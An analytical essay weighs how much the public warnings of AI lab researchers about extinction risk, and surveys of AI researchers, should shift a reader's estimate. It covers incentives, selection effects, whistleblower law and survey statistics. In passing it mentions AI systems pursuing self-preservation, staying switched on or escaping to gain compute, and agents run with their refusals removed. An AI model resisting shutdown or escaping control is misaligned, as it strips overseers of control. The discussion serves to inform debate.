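Liars usually want something in return for a lie, so a person who expects to lose money, friends or prospects by saying something probably believes it. American courts apply this reasoning to hearsay. They normally exclude it, but Federal Rule of Evidence 804(b)(3) makes an exception for a statement against interest when the person who made it can't testify. The statement has to be so damaging to the speaker's finances, property or legal position that a reasonable person would make it only if he believed it.

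Under the rule on statements against interest, a court considers whether the speaker believed what he said, but it also needs the statement to be true. A man who admits to a debt is probably both sincere and right, because he knows what he borrowed. In 1844 some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops in the fields because they expected Christ to return that October. They were just as sincere, but their sacrifice was not evidence that Christ would return.

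The hypothetical alignment lead whose claim raised a reader's estimate from 20% to 33% was assumed to be sincere. If the reader suspects that half of all alignment leads would make the claim whatever they believed, because it is good for business, she would expect to hear it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.65 if it is false. Her estimate would then rise only to 24%. If the lead proves his sincerity by giving up a fortune, her estimate can return to 33%. More proof of sincerity would not raise it further, because her remaining doubt is about whether sincere alignment leads are right.

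### Whether the warnings are marketing

A company that says its product might outwit humans is also telling customers that the product is very intelligent. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* argues that breathless talk of doom tends to inflate AI companies' claims. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, argues that billionaires are campaigning to profit from public panic. The timing adds to the suspicion, because Anthropic was planning its initial public offering. According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, the dispute over Coxon's thread soon extended to the offering.

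Critics have suggested other ways the labs might gain. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calls the doomsday arguments science fiction. Gulf News quotes him as saying the labs find them tempting because they help "recruit certain types of folks". Strict safety rules might also benefit rich labs, which can afford lawyers and testers that start-ups can't. Dnews' *Ακόμη ένας ερευνητής της ΑΙ προειδοποιεί* reports that President Trump dismissed the industry's requests for regulation as a scam.

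The opposite argument is that the warnings hurt the companies whose staff issue them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), published two days after the thread, described the labs as "in full panic" because the public dislikes AI and despises data centres. In their worst case, both American parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the election. That risk would probably lower the price an investor is willing to pay for shares in Anthropic.

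If talk of extinction sold products, other companies would probably use it too. Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia would also profit from a belief that AI is immensely powerful, yet their chief executives have mostly played down the danger. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said there is a "0% chance" that AI will end the world, according to International Business Times UK's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Guarantees '0% Chance' AI Will End the World* (2026). But Huang sells the chips on which AI runs, and a slowdown would reduce his sales. He would probably deny the danger whether or not it was real, so his denial is very weak evidence against it.

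Some evidence counts against the theory that AI labs warn of risk to bring in rules that would hold back their rivals. TechCentral.ie quotes Reuters's judgement that the biggest AI companies want less regulation around the world, "or to shape the rules as they are written". A company that wants less regulation has little reason to frighten people into demanding it, though one that expects regulation anyway might still want to draft it. The price of computers already keeps most newcomers out, so new rules would add only modestly to a large lab's advantage.

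Marketing explains what companies publish better than it explains what the three researchers wrote. Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'* reproduces Anthropic's official reply, which mentions "unprecedented risks" and then "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". A company that presents itself as the careful one has good reason to say both. Its own head of alignment science undercuts that message by saying publicly that there is no plan. Coxon also claims that senior people hide their fears from the press, which is the opposite of advertising them, although he offers only his word for it.

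### What Coxon gave up and Hubinger kept

Shares at Anthropic vest, or become the employee's to keep, after six months. Coxon told Axios that he left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Axios pointed out that researchers who had resigned from Google over safety left after years of work, presumably with their shares already vested.

Accounts of his time at Anthropic differ. TechSpot says he arrived in July 2026, and Tenbarge mentions a report that he stayed about six weeks. In all of these accounts he left before any shares vested, but a shorter stay would mean he gave up less, because he would have had more months left to work for them. None of the accounts gives a value for the shares.

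Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI. If talk of superintelligence makes every leading lab more valuable, he profits from his own warning. But he accused OpenAI by name, and the slowdown he wants would probably reduce the value of his shares. He also gained a very large audience, which some people would prefer to money, though he could hardly have relied on getting it when he resigned.

All this makes it very likely that he believed what he wrote. His sincerity is better evidence about his colleagues' opinions than about the risk of extinction.

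Hubinger still works at Anthropic, and nobody has reported that his post had bad consequences for him. Some critics doubt that a person could fear extinction and stay. NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It* gives three reasons why people do. They may think the benefits are worth the risk, that nobody can make dangerous AI safe without building it, or that a less responsible rival will build it first if they stop. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduces the danger, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. A sincere person could hold any of these views, but they are also convenient for someone with a large salary, so staying is weaker evidence of sincerity than leaving.

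Hubinger's statement in his post that Anthropic "is trying its best" is weak evidence of what he believes, because a loyal employee would write it whether or not it was true. He is unlikely to have written that the company has no plan for superintelligence without believing it, because the admission is awkward for his employer and, since he is responsible for alignment science, probably for him too.

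Promising to make a sacrifice is weaker evidence of sincerity than making one. Drake Thomas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote about destroying the value of his equity for the sake of humanity's chances. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* asked whether he and his colleagues would still do so once the share sale brings in billions. When asked about marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

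### Ideology as a rival explanation

Some critics accept that lab staff are sincere but doubt that evidence persuaded them. The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that Silicon Valley companies have cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding, and have done it so well that "they now seem to believe this myth themselves". He was dismayed that journalists assumed the people who make the technology must know best, and took so little interest in where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from.

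The computer scientist Cal Newport reaches a similar view through a different argument in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He thinks the real worry is a narrow class of AI agents. Such an agent is an ordinary program that prompts a language model for its next step, carries out the answer, and repeats. It becomes hazardous when engineers give it hacking tools, remove the model's refusals and most limits on what the program will carry out, and leave it running unsupervised for days. Newport claims that Anthropic and OpenAI could stop work on these agents with essentially no effect on their projected revenue. He therefore suggests a motive other than money, an ideology of technological salvation in which superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it.

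Newport says he isn't certain and that this is a guess. It also concerns why companies build risky agents, not why Hubinger expects AI to kill people. A person can belong to a movement and still have good reasons for a belief the movement shares. Newport's account is also hard to reconcile with the marketing theory. If the labs are acting "outside market interest", as he puts it, a wish to raise the share price doesn't explain their conduct.

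Suppose Ball and Newport are right that lab staff absorbed their fear from the people around them. That would make the fear worthless as evidence only if staff would have felt it whatever they saw at work, and even then the fear could still be correct. The history gives Ball and Newport some support, because Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the LessWrong forum spread the idea of extinction from AI long before today's models existed. A researcher who already expected extinction from AI in 2016 cannot have learned to expect it from an unreleased model in 2026.

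What Hubinger has learned since joining Anthropic should show up as a change in his estimate. He reported such a change when he said that recursive self-improvement is moving faster than Anthropic had expected, and a listener should take that seriously even if she thinks he joined the company with his mind made up. She cannot tell from his ">10%" whether he would have said 5% or 50% three years earlier. Researchers who give a probability in public could easily add what it used to be and why it changed.

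Sceptics can have ideologies too, and an engineer may have absorbed Silicon Valley's faith that technology always turns out well. People around the labs also differ in their beliefs. The journalist Jasmine Sun, whom Qureshi quotes, describes a man who was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be running things after superintelligence arrived. He thought the AIs deserved the future more. Sun did not think this view was common in the labs, but anyone who held it would have little reason to warn others.

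### Labs that hire the worried

Shared beliefs can affect the evidence before any researcher speaks publicly, because they influence who applies for the job. The commentator Doyle recalls that former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021 after disagreements about OpenAI's direction and concerns over safety. A company with this history attracts applicants who already fear AI, and its interviewers probably see that fear as a sign of good judgement.

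Suppose this kind of hiring means an alignment lead would assert the claim about the labs' evidence with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.8 if it is false. The likelihood ratio falls from 2 to about 1.1, and the reader's estimate rises only from 20% to 22%. She would have learned as much from a random member of the public. Even if the lead is brilliant, sincere and has studied every model the company trained, she learns almost nothing from his alarm, because she could have predicted it from where he works.

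On the same numbers, a calm alignment lead is very informative. He would decline to affirm the claim with probability 0.1 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, so her estimate should fall from 20% to 11%. An alarmed researcher at a company that hires people who doubt the danger would raise her estimate. If he would make the claim with probability 0.2 when it is true and 0.05 when it is false, it should rise from 20% to 50%.

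Nobody knows the true figures for Anthropic, and 0.9 and 0.8 probably understate how much its staff respond to what they see. The company could find out by asking new employees for their estimates on their first day and again a year later. Hiring gives a listener no reason to distrust Hubinger's report that there is no plan, because a more optimistic head of alignment science would also know whether there was one.

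### Whether senior staff worry more

Marks's claim that senior employees worry more may not solve this problem. Worry could grow with rank because it grows with knowledge, but at least three things could produce the pattern, and each would leave different evidence.

| Why senior staff might worry more | What one would expect to find | What their worry would then show |
|---|---|---|
| They see more of the models and plans | The same people become more worried after promotion or after a surprising result | Something about the danger |
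| They joined early, when mainly worried people applied | People hired in the same year are about equally worried, whatever their rank | What early recruits believed before they joined |
| The company keeps and promotes worried people | Calm staff leave or stay junior | What the company rewards |

Early recruitment alone could easily explain why senior staff are more worried about AI risk than junior staff. A lab might hire 100 people in its first years, 60% of them worried, and then 900 more, 20% of them worried. If the early recruits later held the senior posts, senior staff would be three times as likely to be worried as junior staff, even if nobody had learned anything from the work.

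Departures could make the remaining staff more or less worried on average. People who aren't worried may tire of colleagues who are and leave, but some of the most worried people have left from high positions. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on aligning superintelligence, resigned in 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who had headed safeguards research at Anthropic, left, warning that the world is in peril. NDTV's *We Are Summoning An Alien Species* describes both cases. Exits like these make the remaining senior staff less worried on average, so if Marks is right, something else must outweigh this effect.

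Hours before Coxon's thread, Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice-president of research, posted, "For the first time, I am asking myself if things are moving too fast," and added that he honestly wasn't sure, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Under Marks's rule, a vice-president of research should have worried sooner and more. But Clark evidently did not have this doubt when he joined OpenAI, and he came to it while he could see the company's latest work. This one case fits the explanation from knowledge better than the one from recruitment. The July letter also fits Marks's claim, since Fortune reports that Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it.

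These are a few people who happened to come to public notice. Marks works on oversight and probably talks mostly to the senior colleagues who care about it. Until someone surveys lab staff by rank and year of hiring, his remark is useful as a report of whom he has met but adds little to the case for expecting extinction.

### Who chooses to speak

Even if labs hired at random, the researchers who speak publicly would not be a random sample of their staff. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading labs employ 5,000 researchers, and that over a few years one in 500 will become frightened enough to issue a public warning if the danger is small, and one in 100 if it is large. That would produce about 10 warnings in the first case and 50 in the second. A headline about a lab researcher who says AI could kill everyone is almost certain to appear in both cases, so a single headline has a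 likelihood ratio of about 1.

The number of warnings would be much more informative if the people who issued them had decided independently, but in September 2026 they plainly didn't. The nine people on Zeteo's list, including Coxon, all spoke within 72 hours. Dnews reports that Bilal Chughtai, a research engineer who had worked on safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, left the company in July but announced his fears on X only after Coxon's thread. He did not need new evidence about AI to do so. Coxon had drawn attention to the subject and made it less lonely to speak, and a burst of warnings in one week mostly measures those two effects.

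This selection effect matters less for Hubinger than for Coxon. Thousands of people could have written Coxon's thread, and the public heard only from the one who did. Only a handful of people lead alignment research at a major lab, and a careful listener might have wanted their opinions before any of them posted. With so few potential speakers, the one who speaks is less likely to be unusually frightened.

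Interviews can be distorted in the same way as posts. Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, has published video conversations with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who no longer works at a lab, compares humanity's chances to a coin toss. Nanda puts the risk of extinction at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. Palisade, which broadly agrees with Coxon, admits that the sample isn't representative. SMARTmania reports that Palisade approached people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were the most likely to accept, and that safety teams are over-represented. The recordings are a good source on why these people are worried, but not on how many of their colleagues share their concerns.

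A different sample of researchers can give a very different impression. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers about AI, and in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers, "Our survey suggests not". Many of those researchers presumably work outside the labs, so the survey doesn't refute Coxon's account of his colleagues. But it does show that judging researchers' views by counting those who come forward can be very misleading.

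### Lab staff who disagree

Some insiders think the fear is overblown. The BBC spoke to several people who had worked at companies such as OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind. Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të*, an Albanian account of the interviews, reports that some of them responded to the latest warnings with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought the new alarm was exaggerated because it came with so little detail and proof. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that AI models will inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths.

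Rishub Jain spent seven years at DeepMind and founded a safety research company, Sampura Research, in the summer of 2026. He said the mockery was partly because people at AI companies had discussed the idea for years and had not suddenly begun to think that AI would kill everyone. He described expert opinion as much more nuanced than the public debate, and pointed to concrete problems such as users and hackers who get around a model's safety restrictions.

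Based on these interviews, Coxon's "the people building AI" should be "many of the people building AI". The interviews are weaker evidence that the danger is small. Jain's point that the idea is old doesn't make it wrong, and it supports Coxon's claim that insiders already talked about it. Fraser denies that the outcome is inevitable, but Hubinger's estimate doesn't require it to be. The dissenters also chose to speak, or the BBC chose them, just as Palisade chose its speakers.

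An alignment researcher at Anthropic who is calm about AI risk would be the most valuable dissenter, going by the figures for a lab that hires worried people. Mesazhi names no dissenter who fits that description. Clement Delangue, chief executive of the AI company Hugging Face, was blunter than those Mesazhi does name. Business Today quotes him as saying that asking Coxon about extinction is like "asking your AC guy about climate change". Delangue has a point about the forecast, but Coxon mainly discussed what people in the field say to one another, and someone who works in the field is an excellent source on that.

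Calm employees may also be less likely to speak publicly, since a researcher who expects next year to be much like this one has little reason to write a thread about it. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, 300 of them worried. If 5% of the worried and 1% of the others speak in public, the public hears 15 warnings and 7 reassurances, and could conclude that about two thirds of the staff are worried when the true share is 30%.

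### Contracts, careers and the law

Worried staff also have reasons to stay silent. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, joked in his statement that it might get him into more trouble, according to Zeteo. People also keep quiet out of loyalty to colleagues, or because they hope to do more good inside the lab than outside it. If fear of the consequences silences most worried staff, the public will hear too few warnings, and a listener who discounts the existing ones because the people who speak up are unrepresentative could underestimate the risk.

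OpenAI's exit papers once asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and alignment, refused the terms when he left in 2024. NDTV reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner turned down equity worth nearly $1 million rather than sign. OpenAI had dismissed him for allegedly disclosing internal information, but he said the company was punishing him for a memo to the board about weak security. In May 2024, after the journalist Kelsey Piper made the terms public, OpenAI said it would drop them and release most former employees from their promises.

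These refusals are stronger evidence of sincerity than most resignations, because the two men gave up a definite benefit to stay free to speak. The agreements also make the public record of everyone who did sign less reliable as evidence of their views. An outsider who noticed in 2023 that former OpenAI staff rarely criticized the company could not tell whether they were content or bound by contract, particularly since the terms also forbade them to mention the agreement.

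In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter known as "A Right to Warn". According to CoinGeek, they included Kokotajlo and four others who had recently left OpenAI over safety. The signatories asked AI companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and independent experts, and to tolerate open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish employees who go public after other channels have failed.

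California has since written part of this into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. The act bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. The larger developers must also let these employees report such dangers anonymously inside the company, and keep whoever reports one informed of their response.

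The protection is narrower than the 2024 letter demanded. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes Hubinger but may well leave out a pretraining researcher such as Coxon. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act, but not a thread on X. The EU's AI Act extends the EU whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive can protect a public disclosure, for instance when the public is in imminent danger, but only if the disclosure concerns a breach of the law, and a lab can lack a plan for superintelligence without breaking the law.

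Researchers who go public are therefore legally freest to say the things that deserve the least deference. An ordinary confidentiality agreement doesn't stop a researcher from announcing that he personally puts the risk of extinction above 10%, but it may well stop him from describing the failed test that frightened him. One reader of Zeteo's article, exasperated that the nine statements explained so little, wondered whether the researchers had all signed non-disclosure agreements. If they had, they could still take the details to a regulator, who could examine the evidence and publish a finding that doesn't depend on anyone's title.

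## One researcher's view and a survey of many

The public hears only from researchers who choose to speak, but survey organisers can also reach those who would never do so publicly. They define a group, put the same question to everyone in it or to a random sample, and count the people who don't reply as well as those who do. A reader who knows only that one alignment lead puts the risk above 10% can't tell whether he is typical or unusually pessimistic among researchers, but a survey can show her roughly how his estimate compares with theirs.

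It helps to ask everyone the same question, because even one person's view can be reported in several ways. Axios lists Geoffrey Hinton at 10% to 20%. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, did not seem unreasonable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put Hinton's "independent personal assessment" above 50% in *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The figures may cover different periods or reflect his colleagues' opinions to different degrees, but anyone compiling a list of famous people's numbers has to choose between them.

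The choice of group matters even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll at Harvard University in which the audience estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad. Their average answer before the event was 50.5%. AI researchers who had answered nearly the same question in 2023 averaged 16.2%. People who choose to attend an event about extinction tend to be worried about it already, and the paper lists this self-selection first among its reasons for the gap. Its other reasons include slightly different wording and two years of progress in AI.

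### How many independent opinions a survey contains

When people's errors are unrelated, averaging their estimates cancels much of the error. Suppose, for illustration, that a typical respondent misses the true risk by 10 percentage points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The average of 1,000 respondents with unrelated errors would typically miss by only about 0.3 points.

Errors are seldom unrelated, because people in one field take the same courses, read the same papers and lack the same evidence. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, r, which is 0 if two people's errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The effective number of independent opinions among n respondents is then:

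effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which is its typical squared error. If n estimates are independent, the variance of their average is the variance of one estimate divided by n. If the errors are correlated, each person's error overlaps with those of the n − 1 others, which multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (n − 1)r. The effective number is how many independent people would give an equally accurate average.

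| Respondents | Effective number if r = 0 | if r = 0.2 | if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

If respondents' errors have a correlation of r, their answers are equivalent to at most 1/r independent opinions, however many people reply. At r = 0.2, ten respondents whose individual errors are typically 10 points have an average that misses by about 5.3 points, and adding 990 more reduces this only to 4.5. Finding people whose errors have different causes would help more. If the errors of Coxon, Hubinger and Marks, who worked at the same company, have a correlation of 0.6, their three opinions are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, while those of three people from unrelated fields with a correlation of 0.1 would be equivalent to 2.5.

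These values of r are all illustrative, because measuring r for extinction would require knowing the true risk, which nobody does. On questions with known answers, errors partly cancel. In the 2022 tournament, for example, the median forecast was more accurate than the typical participant's. But experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, and averaging couldn't remove that shared error.

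Close agreement also does not show that a shared error is small. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models a survey question about extinction. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. The models' closer agreement does not make them a better authority. Kauk doubts that they judged independently, because they probably echo their training data, which include published expert polls. A chatbot that answers 10% may therefore be repeating a survey result rather than independently confirming it. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources.

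### The AI Impacts surveys of 2023 and 2024

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Katja Grace has led four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 round. The organisers wrote to everyone they could contact who had published in the previous year at one of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. That was about 20,000 people, and 2,778 took part.

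The organisers randomly gave each participant one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They asked how probable it was that this would result:

- from future AI advances
- from human inability to control future advanced AI systems
- from future AI advances within the next 100 years

The first and third questions had a median answer of 5%, and the second had a median of 10%. These medians are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could end humanity, so it can't be more probable than all the ways combined. The inconsistency is in the field's combined answers, since each person saw only one version. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

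Wording had an even larger effect on dates. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116, even though an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues couldn't explain the gap.

The median answer to the general question was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because some respondents gave much higher answers. For example, the invented answers 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 70% have a median of 5% and a mean of about 19%. IFLScience called the survey's 5% a mean, which made the researchers' average estimate seem much lower than it was. A reader who thinks each respondent is equally likely to have the right probability should use the mean, which is about three times the median. The median is safer if she suspects that the highest answers are careless.

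AI Impacts ran the next round of its survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026, the month of Coxon's thread. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that 2,052 people replied. The organisers analysed 1,580 of the responses after removing those from people they had invited by mistake.

| | 2023 round | 2024 round |
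|---|---|---|
| Invited | about 20,000 | 19,874 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median, general question | 5% | 10% |
| Mean, general question | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Gave at least 10% | 41% to 51%, depending on wording | 51%, all three wordings combined |
| Even chance that machines outperform people at every task | 2047 | 2042 |

The mean rose by only about two points, so the doubled median does not show a sharp rise in alarm. People tend to answer in round numbers, so when close to half of a group answers 10% or more, a few changed answers can move the median from 5% to 10%. Earlier surveys also show little change. The median for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in 2016, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey of machine-learning researchers conducted in 2019, found 2%. Many researchers held this worry at about the same strength long before September 2026, so it did not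 originate with Coxon's colleagues that week.

These answers were already 21 months old when they appeared. A smaller, more recent poll suggests published researchers are still divided. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 of them in the first nine days of October 2026. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. But "plausible" isn't a probability and a "major risk" needn't be extinction, so nobody can convert these answers into a p(doom).

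### The people who did not answer

The survey had a response rate of 10%, so if 51% of respondents gave a risk of at least 10%, they made up only about 5% of the people invited. In principle, the true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. Narrowing that range requires some reason to think that the people who didn't respond would have answered similarly to those who did.

Grace offers several in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the 2023 round. She is defending her own work, but a reader can check the reasons without trusting her:

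- The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so most people couldn't have stayed away because they disliked questions about extinction.
- About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few left in disgust when the subject came up.
- Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply than others and gave higher risks when they did, so their absence made the results look calmer.

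Her best evidence comes from participants who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Their median answer was also 5%. They are unlikely to have spent fifteen minutes on a survey because they feared superintelligence, so worried volunteers probably don't explain the 5%.

This answers the charge of non-response bias well, but it raises a different doubt. If people who have barely thought about a question give the same median as the whole field, the median may contain little expert knowledge. Perhaps many respondents wrote 5% to mean only that the danger was small but worth mentioning. AI Impacts itself cites a finding from the report on the 2022 tournament that one group gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower after a change in the prompt. The organisers had shown them examples of rare events, such as a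 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had asked for answers in the form "1 in X".

Grace replies that this effect has appeared only once, and that someone who means 0.0001% would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. She adds that if 5% were a slip, reflection should have lowered the number, but researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers. This second point is weaker, because people who are worried about a danger are more likely to keep thinking about it. But it is hard to believe that all the respondents who wrote 10%, 25% or 50% meant one in a million.

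Critics also distrust the organisers' motives. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the questions and reported criticism of effective altruism's preoccupation with speculative dangers. AI Impacts answers that half of the participants were asked about everyday harms such as misinformation before any question mentioned extinction. In 2022 it had also sent invitations under different logos, which made no systematic difference to the response rate. Neither point settles whether asking about extinction makes people take it more seriously. But if a survey never mentions a danger, respondents may not think of it.

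Portfolio reports that only 3% of the more than 4,000 researchers in the University College London survey named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, since a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something that is happening now. In the 2024 AI Impacts round, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. The London survey had a lower response rate, 4%, so non-response could bias its results at least as much as those of the more alarming surveys.

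### Researchers who never studied the question

Some AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 99% and others at practically zero. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, two thirds of them academics, and asked how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety research.

One of these was instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Soares's argument that an escaped AI would try to get more computers depends on it. In Field's sample, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. The paper's abstract wrongly states that only 21% had heard of it. Scalable oversight, Marks's speciality, was unfamiliar to 58%. Even the alignment problem was unknown,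 or known only by name, to a third of the sample.

Respondents tended to see AI either as a tool that people could switch off if it misbehaved or as an agent that might develop drives of its own. Those who knew the safety literature were less likely to see it as a tool. For example, 15% of people familiar with scalable oversight agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that much of the scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research.

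If he is right, a sceptic who has published fifty papers on image recognition deserves less deference about extinction than their reputation suggests. But the data fit equally well with the explanation that people who already fear AI are more likely to read about the danger and learn its vocabulary, just as astrologers know more astrological terms than astronomers do. Roughly ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most from a single fellowship programme, which is too few to represent a profession. The correlations were also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounted for about 9% of the variation in whether people thought they could always switch an AI off.

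Field also ran a small experiment that counts against his explanation. He had each participant read one of four short texts, three of them about the dangers of advanced technology, and then asked about their beliefs again. Hardly anyone's opinion changed. If ignorance were the main obstacle, the reading should have helped, though a five-minute text may be too short to make much difference.

Most participants (77%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought that people overstate those risks. At least a fifth of the sample must therefore have believed both. Headlines that divide the field into "doomers" and deniers don't describe these people accurately.

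### Where Hubinger's figure falls

Hubinger put the risk that everyone dies within ten years above 10%. Half of the researchers in the 2024 round gave more or less the same answer to the survey's general question, but that question had no deadline and covered the permanent disempowerment of humanity as well as its extinction. The similar figures therefore don't show that his view is typical of his field.

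Comparing Hubinger's estimate with the survey answers requires a guess about how much of a respondent's total risk is extinction before 2036. Suppose, with invented fractions, that a researcher attributes 80% of his total risk to extinction and expects half of that before 2036. His total would have to be 25% to give a ten-year extinction risk of 10%, and 26% of respondents in 2024 gave at least that much. If he instead attributes half of his total risk to extinction and expects a quarter of that before 2036, his total would have to be 80%. In 2023, only about one researcher in twenty gave a figure above 70%.

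The stricter assumptions seem closer to what respondents had in mind. Some commented on outcomes other than extinction, and AI Impacts thinks literal extinction may account for only a small part of their answers. They also expected slower progress than Hubinger fears. In the 2023 round, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would become vastly better than people at every profession within two years of matching them at all tasks. Hubinger's lower bound is therefore probably higher than the figure three quarters of these researchers would have given, and perhaps nineteen in twenty.

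Hubinger may still be right, because he knows things that most conference authors don't. But a journalist who writes that "half of AI researchers agree" with him is mistaken. Half of them agree with a much weaker, though still alarming, claim.

### Which experts to ask

Even a survey with a perfect response rate can ask the wrong people. AI Impacts defines an expert as someone who has recently published at a leading conference. Outsiders can check who meets this definition, and it doesn't depend on a person's opinions on AI risk. However, it includes many people who have never considered extinction and probably misses many who work at labs. Portfolio reports that the organisers expect lab researchers to be under-represented because the leading companies publish less and less at these conferences.

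One could survey safety specialists instead. They know the arguments, but many of them went into safety work because they found those arguments convincing. Field's respondents rated the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. A survey of specialists would also leave out someone who examined the case for extinction risk ten years ago, found it weak and went back to work on translation software, although that person's judgement would be just as relevant.

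*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a Delphi study of 272 experts. In a Delphi study, the organisers ask a panel the same questions more than once and show the members a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The organisers of this one admitted people with at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial research contributions, and included policy advisers and governance specialists. Such a panel is more likely to know how institutions behave than a sample of programmers is. But when members revise their answers after seeing the group's, their errors become more alike, so their final agreement rests on fewer independent judgements than it appears to.

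NDTV reports an estimate, apparently from this study, of a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years unless there are more safeguards. "Catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, and a single very bad cyberattack could cause losses that large. The figure matches Hubinger's lower bound and the AI Impacts median, but the three are estimates of different events, so they aren't independent confirmations of one danger.

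Lab staff would be the best group to survey to test Coxon's and Marks's claims about what their colleagues believe. An anonymous survey of every research employee at the leading labs, with a high response rate, would replace "many of the people building AI" with a percentage. It would be weaker evidence about the probability of extinction, because lab staff share employers and discussions, which makes r large.

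Each step of the forecast needs different knowledge, so organisers could also ask the people who know most about each step, including specialists in emergencies and epidemics. They could then combine the answers into an overall estimate, and readers would see which step caused the disagreement.

### Open letters and official assessments

The 2023 statement on extinction that Altman and Russell signed is a single sentence, which ranks the risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind also signed it, and *If Anyone Builds It* counts more than 300 AI scientists among the signatories. The statement shows that these people endorsed that ranking, which is narrower than the consensus it is often cited to prove.

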